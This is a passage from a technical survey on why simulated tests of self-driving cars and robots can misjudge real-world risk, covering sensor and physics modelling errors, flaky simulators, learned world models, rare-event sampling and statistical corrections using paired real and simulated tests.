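In the survey, "scenario" means only the road, its surroundings and conditions such as weather. Errors arise because modellers build the virtual street once, from maps, scans or standard parts, while the real street keeps changing. Lane markings wear off, hedges grow and roadworks narrow the lane. Suppose a modeller leaves out an overgrown hedge beside the crossing. In simulation, the car detects the pedestrian at 14 metres and stops. On the real street, the hedge hides her until she is 11 metres away, and the car hits her at about 17 km/h even with dry-road friction.

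Weather is harder to model because it affects several components at once. Rain makes the road slippery, scatters laser pulses and makes people hurry. A simulator can also draw a wet road without making it slippery. Unless the test team lowers the friction to match, the car will brake as if the road were dry. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) used CARLA to draw the road and CarSim to compute the car's motion, and set the friction in CarSim according to the wetness that CARLA displayed.

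Simulated road users, like SMIRK's pedestrians, tend to be too consistent, because every additional behaviour needs its own model and data to calibrate it. Suppose a scripted pedestrian starts to cross a 3.5-metre lane at 1.4 metres per second when the car is about 42 metres, or three seconds, away. She should be clear in 2.5 seconds, so the planner does not brake, and the simulation ends without a collision. A real pedestrian may notice the car after two seconds and freeze with 70 centimetres of the lane still to cross. The car is then about 14 metres away, and whether it can stop in time depends on the road's friction. A traffic model can match the average speeds and gaps in a recording and still lack this behaviour, because rare hesitations barely change the averages.

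Unrealistic actors cause false alarms too. Human drivers often slow down to let a merging car in. If simulated drivers hold their speed, the test car may run out of road or force its way in, and the test records a failure that real drivers would have prevented.

### What the sensors register

A basic simulated lidar follows a straight line from the sensor to the nearest surface and reports the distance. In real rain, some laser pulses hit drops or spray and return early, so the sensor records points in empty air. Others lose too much energy for the sensor to detect, and a wet road can reflect a pulse away from the sensor like a mirror. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, more detailed models include how weather weakens the pulse, how reflective surfaces are and how individual points are lost. Developers calibrate or check these models against real measurements, and three studies in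 the survey used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray.

The lost returns delay the car's reaction. Many automotive lidars scan the scene about ten times a second. If rain removes the pedestrian from two successive scans, the car reacts 0.2 seconds later and travels another 2.8 metres before braking. It now needs 15.1 metres to stop and hits her at about 16 km/h, even if the brakes perform as well as in the simulator.

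Rain affects radar less, but radar waves bounce off metal. A wave that bounces off a guard rail before reaching a vehicle returns late and from the wrong direction, so the sensor reports a "ghost", an object that does not exist. A parked van's strong reflection can also drown out the weak reflection of a person standing beside it. A simulator that traces only direct reflections leaves out both effects, so a car that passes the van smoothly in simulation may brake hard for a ghost or fail to detect the person on a real road. The survey lists 10 studies of radar perception, compared with 23 of lidar and 56 of cameras, so radar models have had the least scrutiny.

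Simulated camera images differ from real ones in texture, glare, noise and blur. People cannot judge by eye whether these differences matter, because a neural network may respond to details that a person ignores. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that real and synthetic images can look alike yet produce different internal representations and responses in a network. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used generative networks to make simulated images more realistic. The usual image-quality measures did not consistently track how the driving systems behaved.

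### Perception error models

Tests that give the planner the true position of every object exclude perception errors. A perception error model puts them back. It takes the true state of the simulated world, W, and returns the state that a perception system might plausibly report:

W′ = W + E

Here E stands for any kind of error. The model may shift the pedestrian by half a metre, label her a cyclist or drop her from the list of objects, and the planner then works from W′. This takes far less computing than rendering images and running a detector on them, so developers can run many more tests.

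Engineers can build a model of perception errors by running a real perception system on recorded drives and comparing its output with correct labels. The modeled error should depend on the object's position and type, how much of it is blocked from view, and the system's output a moment earlier.

The dependence on earlier output is easy to get wrong. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses the pedestrian in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the next five frames is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But misses tend to come in runs, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next. If each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%, even though the overall miss rate is the same. Missing five frames means half a second without a detection, which adds almost seven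 metres to the stopping distance.

An error model leaves out whatever its recordings do not contain. A model fitted to daytime drives cannot reliably predict errors at dusk, and one fitted to gentle driving will not include the effect of hard braking, which tips the camera towards the road. An error model also works without images, so it cannot respond to the visual details that cause many errors. SMIRK's filter, for example, probably rejected the construction worker because of his clothes. A model whose only input was that a pedestrian stood 30 metres away in full view would have predicted the same miss rate for him as for anyone else in that position.

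An error model may be insufficient even if it closely matches the statistics of a detector's real errors. Researchers have constructed perception errors that score well on standard quality measures but still make a planner fail. Developers also have to recheck the error model whenever they retrain the detector.

### Position, brakes and processing time

Localisation is the car's estimate of its own position and motion. In the real world, satellite signals bounce off buildings and wheel sensors give the wrong speed when the tyres slip, but many simulator tests give the driving software the true values. If the car is doing 50 km/h and the estimate is 45, the planner will underestimate the braking distance by 19%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and the car may brake too late. A test with perfect localisation cannot reveal this problem. Of the 235 studies in the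 survey, 105 leave localisation out of their set-up. Seven include position estimation among their research targets, but none treats localisation as the aspect of the gap it addresses.

Actuation covers steering, brakes and the motion of the vehicle. Friction is the most obvious source of error because it varies with water, temperature, road surface and tyre wear, and simulators often reduce these to one number. Wang and colleagues point out that common driving simulators use vehicle models from game engines, which were not intended as a reference for vehicle dynamics. CarSim, a standard engineering tool, computes tyre forces, suspension movement and the shift of weight between the wheels, and in their set-up it did so 2,000 times a second.

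In the CarSim data, braking distance depended strongly on speed and friction and only slightly on vehicle type. Pitch under braking depended more on the vehicle than on speed. A simulator used to test stopping distance must therefore model friction accurately above all, while one used to test whether the camera keeps the pedestrian in view must also model the suspension accurately.

The remaining component is the car's computer, with the control software that runs on it. Developers usually simulate on powerful machines, and a simulator can pause its clock until the driving software has finished each step. The chip in the car is often slower and shares its time between many tasks, and traffic keeps moving while it computes. With μ at 0.9, the car in the example avoids the pedestrian only if the total delay is at most 0.22 seconds. If its chip takes 0.25 seconds because a crowded street has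 many objects to process, the car hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only two studies that modelled the timing of computing hardware. One calibrated its model against measurements from a real processor, and the other added artificial delays.

Errors in different components also combine. If the real friction is 0.8 instead of 0.9, or the real delay is 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the car needs 13.7 metres to stop and still avoids the pedestrian. With both errors, it needs 15.1 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h. A team that checked each component separately would have found no problem.

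Errors can also cancel, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose a simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.9 when the real value is 0.8, and a braking delay of 0.2 seconds when the real delay is 0.1. It predicts the right stopping distance at 50 km/h, 13.7 metres. At 80 km/h it predicts 32.4 metres, but the real car needs 33.7. A comparison at 50 km/h alone would make the simulator look accurate.

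### When the same test gives different results

A simulator can give different results when the same test is repeated. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing in it has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied flakiness in five set-ups that paired the simulators CARLA and BeamNG with different driving software. They ran each test several times and scored every run, for example by the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle. They measured "soft flakiness" as the spread between a test's highest and lowest scores, and called a test "hard flaky" if some runs passed and others failed. In one hard flaky test, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another.

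The share of hard-flaky tests varied with the set-up and the safety requirement. It was 4% to 16% for CARLA with its built-in controller and 22% to 66% for BeamNG with its own, although the paper's introduction gives a higher maximum of 74%. The share was 1% when the car only had to keep its lane on an otherwise empty road. This suggests that tests are least repeatable in busy scenes, which safety testers need most.

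In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving software. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). In a motorway cut-in, the other vehicle sometimes pulled ahead of the test car before changing lanes and caused a severe collision. In other runs, it changed lanes while still behind the test car, which recovered from a milder impact. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator tested with simpler driving software and scenarios, the number of violations changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

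The paper also reports that the similarity between repeated CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. This drop is less severe than it sounds because the measure multiplies together the similarity of every observation and action, about 480 items by then. An average similarity of 99.5% per item would give the same figure. The changed outcomes are better evidence of a practical problem.

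Some variation between runs is deliberate. A simulator may drop lidar points at random or let drivers choose between several actions, and engineers can repeat a run by fixing the seed of the random-number generator. Unintended variation is harder to control. Game engines run many tasks in parallel, and these can finish in a different order each time. Rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, and a camera image may reach the driving software slightly earlier or later. Amini and colleagues attribute the variation to the simulator or its connection with the driving software, because the neural networks they tested gave the same output for the same input. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which includes a mobile robot among its case studies, also lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processing as causes.

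Non-determinism is variation between runs of the same simulation, so it is distinct from the reality gap, which is the difference between simulation and the real world. A simulator that always sets friction to 0.9 can produce the same stopping distance in a thousand runs, and that distance will still be wrong for a wet road. Repeating a test therefore reveals non-determinism but not a constant error.

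Non-determinism can look like a reality gap. If a car passes a test once in simulation and then fails it on a track, a second simulated run might have failed too. Track tests also vary, since no driver or dummy moves exactly the same way twice, so a fair comparison needs several runs both in simulation and on the track.

### Learned simulators

A world model has to reproduce most of the same things, but nobody programs them separately. One network may generate the road, the people, the sensor data and the car's apparent motion together, so engineers cannot look up the friction coefficient and correct it.

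World models for driving commonly generate video in steps, basing each new part on earlier ones, and many keep no lasting record of the objects in the scene. If a van hides a pedestrian for two seconds, the model has to recreate her from the earlier video, and it may produce a different person or nobody. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, lists disappearing objects, inconsistent camera views and implausible motion among the faults of long simulations. These faults can make a safety test misleading, since a car can pass because the pedestrian it would have hit disappeared, or brake for one the model invented.

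Small errors accumulate because each step builds on the last. The survey cites work that attributes part of this drift to training models on short clips when they later have to generate long sequences. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) distinguishes structural drift (the layout of the scene changes), identity drift (a particular car or person gradually becomes another) and a decline in image quality. Developers advertise that their models remain stable for anywhere from 40 seconds to a minute or more. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) objects that there is no common test for these claims, or even an agreed definition of "staying stable".

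World models are also weak at predicting the results of unusual actions. This is a serious problem for safety tests, which depend on seeing what happens when a system does something wrong. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, measures what it calls optimism bias. It takes a sequence of actions that succeeds, alters it so that it should fail, and checks whether the world model predicts the failure. A score of 0 means the model predicts the failures, and a score of 1 means it always predicts success. A model with a strong optimism bias could generate a video in which a robot's gripper closes on empty air beside a cup and the cup still rises, or one in which the braking car brakes too late and still stops in time.

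Checking whether a model's predictions agree with one another may not catch such errors. *IMPLY* (2026) considers a world model that predicts what happens when a robot pushes an object at several speeds. Each prediction implies a certain mass and friction, so the predictions should all fit one object. But a model whose predictions don't depend on the real object can still produce a perfectly consistent set for an imaginary one. Consistency alone picked the right evidence for 52% of objects, no better than chance, but comparing the predictions with two observed pushes was enough to expose a model of this kind.

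Wang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of vehicle physics in world models. They tested 12 models on manoeuvres such as emergency braking and lane changes, at four levels of friction. After training 11 of the models further on CarSim-based videos, they generated new clips, recovered the car's motion from the images and compared it with CarSim's calculation. For the car's path, ten of the 12 models came within 20% of the reference videos' score. The models generally did worse on dynamic consistency, which measures whether the motion is physically possible and responds correctly to changes in conditions such as friction and speed. The best model reached 91.6% of the reference score, and nine of the 12 reached 78% or less.

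One part of that score uses the friction circle, a limit on how hard a car can brake and turn at the same time:

√(a₁² + a₂²) ≤ μg

where a₁ is the acceleration along the car's direction of travel and a₂ is the acceleration to the side. The reference videos stayed within the limit in 90% of the frames tested, which gives an idea of the measurement error. The best world model managed 74% and the worst 39%. In emergency braking, the typical error in the car's speed ranged from about 5 km/h to 33 km/h, depending on the model. The larger figure exceeds the speed at which the car in the braking example hits the pedestrian.

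Visual quality was a poor guide to vehicle dynamics. DrivingWorld ranked first for dynamics but ninth for appearance, and the best-looking model ranked eighth for dynamics. The comparison is limited because DrivingWorld and the other specialised driving models received the car's path as an input, while the general video models received only a first image and a written description. The test also used a simulation as its reference and involved a single car without interacting traffic.

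Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *WorldLens*, using a broader set of tests. Models with convincing textures often broke physical laws, those with stable geometry fell short in behaviour, and no model did well on every test. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) concludes that visual fidelity is necessary for a world model but insufficient. In safety testing, whether visual fidelity is necessary depends on the use, since a planner that receives a list of objects needs no images.

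### Exploiting the simulator's errors

Optimisation makes simulator errors more dangerous because it seeks them out. For any control policy,

simulated score = real score + simulator error

Training raises the simulated score, whether the gain comes from better real-world performance or from simulator error. Suppose 1,000 policies would perform equally well in reality, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. Although the errors average zero, the highest simulated score will typically be about 16 points too high. Searching over more policies increases this overstatement.

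In real training, simulator errors are systematic, which can make them more harmful than random errors. If a simulator overstates grip, every policy that brakes late benefits, so training can move steadily toward late braking. Similarly, a world model with an optimism bias would reward actions that should fail.

It is difficult to prove afterwards that a policy failed because it had exploited an error in the simulator. In the 2018 robot-car contest, programs that followed the lane well in simulation did not work on the real robots. Exploitation could have caused this, but so could unfamiliar camera images. To find out which, a team would have to correct the suspected error in the simulator and check whether the policy then performs worse in simulation.

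In a search for failures, the same kind of selection produces false alarms. The search selects for low safety scores, so it favours tests in which the simulator makes the car look worse than it is. Amini and colleagues compared random testing that ran each test once with a version that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. The second version found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the case. Some of that increase comes from repetition alone, because a test that fails in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten.

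Many of these failures, like the collision with the bicycle, were plausible, but others were not. In one CARLA run the car left the road for no apparent reason, drove into a parking lot and crashed into a building, although another run of the same test was uneventful. A search guided by the worst result would rate that test highly and might generate more like it. However, the car was using CARLA's built-in controller, which Amini and colleagues suspect of causing some of the instability, so the search may have found a fault in the driving software as well as in the simulation.

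*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses searches that prioritize failures on which two simulators agree. Stocco reports a validity score of 99 for failures from a search that used the simulators BeamNG and DonkeyCar together, compared with 62 for BeamNG alone and 46 for DonkeyCar alone. This suggests that many failures found with a single simulator are specific to it. Agreement does not prove that a failure is real, though, because two simulators can share an error. A search across both will also miss collisions caused by pedestrians hesitating if neither simulator models that behavior.

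## What can simulated tests say about real-world risk?

A search can show that a car is capable of hitting a pedestrian, but the decision to deploy it also depends on how often that would happen. To estimate this in simulation, engineers need a probability for each possible encounter and a simulator that works out how the encounter ends. The risk r is the total probability of the encounters that end in failure:

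r = Σ p(x) f(x)

Here x is an encounter, described by numbers such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. Its probability on real roads is p(x), and f(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for estimating the probability of an accident instead of trying to prove that a car always behaves correctly, because correct behaviour is hard to define. For example, a car may be right to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. The paper mainly measures the shortest time to collision in each simulated drive and estimates how often that time falls below a threshold.

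### Sampling rare failures

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo sampling, draws encounters at random according to their assumed real-world frequencies and counts the failures. If the car fails in a fraction r of encounters, n runs produce about nr failures, and the relative error of the estimated failure rate (its standard error divided by r) is about 1/√(nr). For a failure rate of one in a million encounters, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years.

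Importance sampling reaches the same precision with far fewer runs. It draws dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then counts each one for less. If the simulator draws encounter x with probability q(x), the weight of that run is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimate is the average of w(x) f(x) over all runs. For example, if a pedestrian steps out ten metres ahead in one real encounter in 10,000 but in one simulated run in ten, each of those runs has a weight of 0.001.

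If one simulated run in ten ends in failure and every failure has a weight of 0.00001, the average is 0.1 × 0.00001, again one in a million, but about 900 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. The Michigan group's accelerated traffic depends on the same kind of weighting.

Ideally, the weights would all be equal. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that a perfect choice of q would eliminate the sampling error, but that finding it requires knowing the failure probability in advance. Engineers therefore approximate this q, often starting from dangerous scenarios that a search has already found.

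The estimate can be badly wrong if the approximation misses one type of failure. Suppose half of the real risk comes from pedestrians who turn back in the middle of the road, and q produces such a failure only once in a million runs. A test of 900 runs will almost certainly contain none, so the estimate will be about half the true value, with misleadingly small error bars. If one does occur, its weight of 0.5 will push the estimate to more than 500 times the true value.

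Importance sampling gives estimates that are correct on average over many repetitions of a test, but a team normally runs the test once. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) therefore recommends sampling distributions with several peaks, so that each kind of failure has a reasonable chance of appearing in that one run.

### Four sources of error

Sampling is only one of the reasons why an estimate can miss the real risk.

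| Source of error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | By chance, the runs contain fewer failures than usual | More simulated runs |
| Scenario frequencies | Pedestrians step out close to the car more often than the team assumed | More data on real traffic |
| Simulator behaviour | The simulated tyres grip too well on wet roads | Comparison with real tests, and a better simulator |
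| Missing hazards | No simulated pedestrian ever turns back | Incident reports, hazard workshops and physical tests |

The four errors add up. Suppose a team estimates 1.0 failures per million encounters, with a standard error of 0.1. With the right scenario frequencies, the same simulator would have given 1.5. If it had also modelled wet roads correctly, it would have given 2.5. Hazards missing from the simulator add another 1.0, so the real risk is 3.5 per million. Running a hundred times as many simulations would reduce the standard error to 0.01, but the estimate would still be about 2.5 per million too low.

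Some of these errors can partly cancel out, but missing hazards always lower the estimate because failures that the simulator cannot produce are never counted.

### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

Errors in the assumed frequencies directly affect the result, because p(x) appears in every weight. If pedestrians step out ten metres ahead twice as often as the team assumed, each failure of that kind gets half the weight it should.

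In *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) used a problem with a known answer to measure how misleading a confidence interval can be when it ignores error in a simulation's inputs. They estimated the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which is about one in 3.5 million. Treating the variable's mean and standard deviation as unknown, they estimated both from a sample of data. They then calculated the probability by importance sampling, with a 95% confidence interval that allowed only for error from the importance sampling. The interval contained the true answer 1.8% of the time when the mean and standard deviation came from 100 data points, and 19% of the time when they came from 10,000.

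Estimated probabilities of rare events are very sensitive to small modeling errors because they depend on the far tail of a distribution. For a standard normal variable, overestimating the standard deviation by 5% more than triples the estimated probability of exceeding 5, and an error of that size is common with 100 data points.

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new simulations. They draw many random resamples from the traffic data, refit the frequencies to each one, and recalculate the weights of the existing runs. The spread of the estimates shows how much the answer depends on the data. In the test problem, intervals built this way contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

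They also applied the method to cars cutting in on a motorway, using 12,304 recorded lane changes and up to 100,000 simulated runs. Allowing for uncertainty in the frequencies raised the upper limit on the crash probability by about half. Adding more runs narrowed the interval for sampling error but did not change the interval for uncertainty in the frequencies.

Even this remedy depends on the team choosing the right type of distribution. Huang and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the lane changes. If very close cut-ins are more common than an exponential curve implies, neither interval will show it.

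Some studies covered by the literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) simply assume that every value in a variable's range is equally likely. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes storing a real-world frequency with each scenario in a shared database, but leaves others to calculate those frequencies.

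Real data sources also give different crash rates. In *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), the rate from a study of ordinary drivers in instrumented cars was about ten times the rate from records of non-fatal crashes. Part of the difference arises because one source counts crashes and the other counts vehicles in crashes, but a team still has to decide which rate its simulator should match.

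Some simulators, including TeraSim, adjust the probabilities of simulated drivers' mistakes to match crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) makes this adjustment by assuming that doubling a mistake's probability doubles the crashes it causes. That is reasonable when one mistake is enough to cause a crash, but when a crash takes two mistakes of the same kind by different drivers, doubling the mistake's probability would roughly quadruple the crashes.

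### How small errors accumulate

Errors in the simulator's behaviour are harder to quantify. A closed-loop simulation computes an encounter in steps, perhaps ten per second, each starting from the result of the one before. Mathematicians have worked out how far off the final result can be if each step is slightly wrong.

Their usual measure of the error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. Suppose the simulator gives a pedestrian a 1.0% chance of stopping in the next tenth of a second, but the real chance is 1.1%. If the simulator is otherwise accurate, the total variation is 0.001.

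Let e be the largest total variation between simulation and reality in any single step. Now picture the two running side by side, matched so that they stay identical for as long as possible. At each step they separate with a probability of at most e, so after H steps they are still identical with a probability of at least (1 − e)ᴴ. While they are identical, a failure in one is a failure in the other. The two failure probabilities can therefore differ by no more than

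1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ He

With e = 0.001 and H = 100 (ten seconds of driving), He is 0.1, so a simulated risk of one in a million is compatible with a real risk of almost 10%. The bound could still support a modest claim, for instance that a robot drops fewer than one object in five, but not a claim about one-in-a-million failures. To keep the possible difference below one in a million over 100 steps, e would have to be below one in a hundred million. Checking an error that small would take hundreds of millions of observations of real traffic.

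Reinforcement learning has a well-known version of this result, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It concerns a policy's value V, the total reward it can expect, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets the rewards themselves right, then

| V in simulation − V in reality | ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

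Here 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. The lemma contains the square of this quantity because the value can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). Dividing by that maximum gives roughly H × e again.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) showed that the classic formula overstates the error by counting some of it repeatedly, even though simulation and reality cannot separate again once they have separated. For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the correction only lowers the bound from 9.9% of the maximum value to 9.0%. For the same γ and e = 0.02, it lowers the bound from an impossible 198% to 66%.

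Nobody can improve the corrected bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it exactly. In one world, the system stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it leaves that state with probability e at each step and never returns. A similar case would arise if a simulator's pedestrians never froze in front of the car, but real pedestrians did so with probability e at each step and the car always hit them.

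Most simulators do better than the worst case, partly because many of their errors, such as a pedestrian looking left instead of right, do not affect safety. A car also measures its surroundings again at every step, so it can correct a small deviation before it grows. And the worst errors may occur in situations that the car rarely reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a form of the lemma that replaces the largest error with an average over the situations the policy visits in the simulator.

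Total variation can also exaggerate tiny physical differences. If a simulator predicts a single position for the car and the real car always ends up one millimetre away, the predicted and real outcomes never coincide, so the total variation is 1, its maximum, although the error would almost never matter. Measures based on physical distance avoid this problem, but they require an assumption about how quickly a small displacement can grow, because near a braking threshold such a displacement can determine whether the car hits someone.

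### Correcting simulated results with real ones

A team can also measure the simulator's error directly and correct for it. It runs a few scenarios both in simulation and on a track, then adds the average difference to the result of a much larger set of simulated runs:

estimate = average of N simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over n pairs

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average result from simulation by the average difference between matched real and simulated tests. For example, if the simulated car stops 2.1 metres short of the pedestrian on average, and the real car stops 0.3 metres closer to her than the simulated car does in the same tests, the estimated average for the real car is 1.8 metres.

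The correction works however biased the simulator is, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the scenarios. Its precision depends on how much the simulator's error varies between scenarios, not on the error's average size. If a simulator overstated every margin by exactly three metres, for example, a single pair would be enough to measure the error.

For example, let the safety margin have a standard deviation of 1 metre, both in reality and in simulation, and let the real-minus-simulated difference have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. With 25 pairs and 10,000 further simulated runs, the standard error of the estimate is

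√(0.4² / 25 + 1² / 10,000) ≈ 0.08 metres

The 25 real runs alone would give a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 metres, and reaching 0.08 metres without a simulator would take about 150 real runs. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the paired runs, so even a million simulated runs would barely reduce it.

A weak simulator can make this estimate worse than the real data alone. When real and simulated results vary equally, the correlation ρ between them has to exceed about 0.5 for the simulator to help. The method of control variates deals with this by multiplying the simulated results by a coefficient, which is close to zero if the simulator predicts little. With the best coefficient, the variance of the estimate is

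(1/n) × (1 − ρ² N / (N + n)) × (variance of one real result)

This variance is never larger than the variance from the n real runs alone. But the team has to estimate the coefficient and the correlation from the same few pairs, so it may understate the error.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested prediction-powered inference on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. One policy had learned to pick up only a tomato. To measure how well it handled other objects, the team tested it on about 120 real objects and on simulated versions of them. They then ran 100 analyses, each combining 60 randomly chosen real-simulated pairs with simulations of up to 700 additional objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The confidence interval for the average score was about 14% narrower than with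 real tests alone, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed to get an equally narrow interval.

For a second policy, which had learned several objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the team left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. The robot did better from the other positions, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences. This is discouraging for safety-critical systems, which should succeed almost every time.

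The guarantee behind these intervals requires the paired and extra objects to come from the same population. In the experiment, the extra objects came from online collections of 3D models, because nobody has thousands of real objects with matching models. Badithela and colleagues removed object types with no real counterpart, which reduces the mismatch but cannot rule it out.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger reduction in real testing for driving. The team paired 138 real drives through intersections with reconstructions of the same scenes, using the same driving software, and added 781 simulated drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results exceeded 0.99, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 drives for the same precision. Reconstructions based on recorded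 drives are likely to match them closely, so a simulator that builds new scenes may do much worse.

The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot whose real and simulated speed errors had a correlation of 0.07. The team then used 50 of its 200 pairs of real and simulated results to train a network that predicted the real results from the simulated ones, which raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues write that matching this precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure excludes the 50 pairs used for training. If they are included, the saving is about 5 tests in 200.

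Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that neither importance sampling nor correction with pairs turns abundant simulation into a matching gain in reliability. They give more weight to a real test when a varied set of simulators confidently predicts that its result will be above or below the running average. They prove that this beats an ordinary average only if the weighting reduces variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces.

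All of these methods estimate an average. An average margin of 1.8 metres gives little information about the one encounter in a million in which the margin is zero. Luo and colleagues leave such extreme cases to future work.

A team can apply the correction to passes and failures instead of distances, but a few pairs then provide very little evidence. If the simulation and track results agree in all 25 pairs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/25, or 12%, on the rate of disagreement (the exact formula gives 11%). Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million pairs without a disagreement. Each pair includes a track test, so the team would again face the mileage problem that simulation was meant to solve.

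Testing the same scenario in simulation and on a track tells a team more about risk if the scenario is dangerous. Suppose pedestrians step out within 15 metres of the car in one encounter in 100,000, according to traffic data, and suppose simulation and track agree in 25 randomly chosen scenarios of this kind. With 95% confidence, the simulator misses failures in at most 12% of such scenarios, so these failures add at most 0.12 × 0.00001 to the risk, or 1.2 per million encounters. But the team has to know which scenarios are dangerous, and it would have no reason to test one on the track if the simulator wrongly showed it to be harmless.

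### Statistical bounds on the gap

Paired tests can also limit how far a single prediction is likely to be from reality. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, gave robots random commands, compared each robot's position and heading a moment later with a simple model's prediction, and recorded the largest difference. If N comparisons come independently from a fixed distribution, then with confidence

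1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

at most a share ε of further comparisons from that distribution will exceed the recorded maximum. For small wheeled robots, 600 comparisons gave ε = 0.5% with 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot, 100 comparisons gave 3%.

Akella and colleagues then let the simulated robots deviate by up to the recorded maximum at every step, and looked for controllers that could still avoid obstacles and reach their goals. The controllers they chose succeeded in all 40 later hardware tests with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one. By the same formula, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

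The limit applies to one step at a time, so it is subject to the accumulation problem. A run could last 200 steps, over which an allowance of 0.5% per step adds up to 100%. The limit also applies only to commands and positions like those in the comparisons. A controller steering around an obstacle may give quite different commands from a random generator.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lets the limit vary with the robot's state and action, so the limit can be tighter where the model is accurate. It also allows for simulators whose results vary from run to run. An earlier controller, designed for a simulator without such variation, crashed in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The new method assumes that the models' predictions change only gradually from one state to the next and that their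 random variation has a known limit. It compares a simple model with a detailed simulator and assumes that the detailed simulator is close to reality, so its guarantee does not extend to the physical robot.

Conformal prediction assumes less about the errors. A team collects n paired tests and ranks the simulator's errors from smallest to largest. To allow a share α of misses, it sets the limit at the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 tests of braking distance and α = 10%, the limit is the 90th smallest error. The next test must be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the order of the tests does not affect their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the limit with a probability of at least 90%.

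Rare failures again require a lot of data, because the method cannot give a finite limit unless α is at least 1/(n + 1). Setting α to one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 paired tests. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 5% of the tests take place on wet roads, the limit could fail in every wet-road test and still hold in 90% of tests overall.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) describes a related method for limiting false confidence. It uses pairs of simulated and real outcomes to set the threshold of a warning system, so that no more than a chosen share of unsafe situations pass without a warning. The threshold depends on the simulator's predictions for situations that turned out to be unsafe in reality, and a developer of a fairly safe system will have few of those.

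Exchangeability fails when a team calibrates its limits in simulation and uses them in the real world. Two papers from November 2026 measured the effect on SPEED+, a public set of spacecraft images. A spacecraft that approaches a satellite to repair or remove it has to work out the satellite's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. SPEED+ contains labelled synthetic images of one satellite and real photographs of a physical model of it. Some photographs were taken in soft light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and others under a harsh lamp that imitates direct sun.

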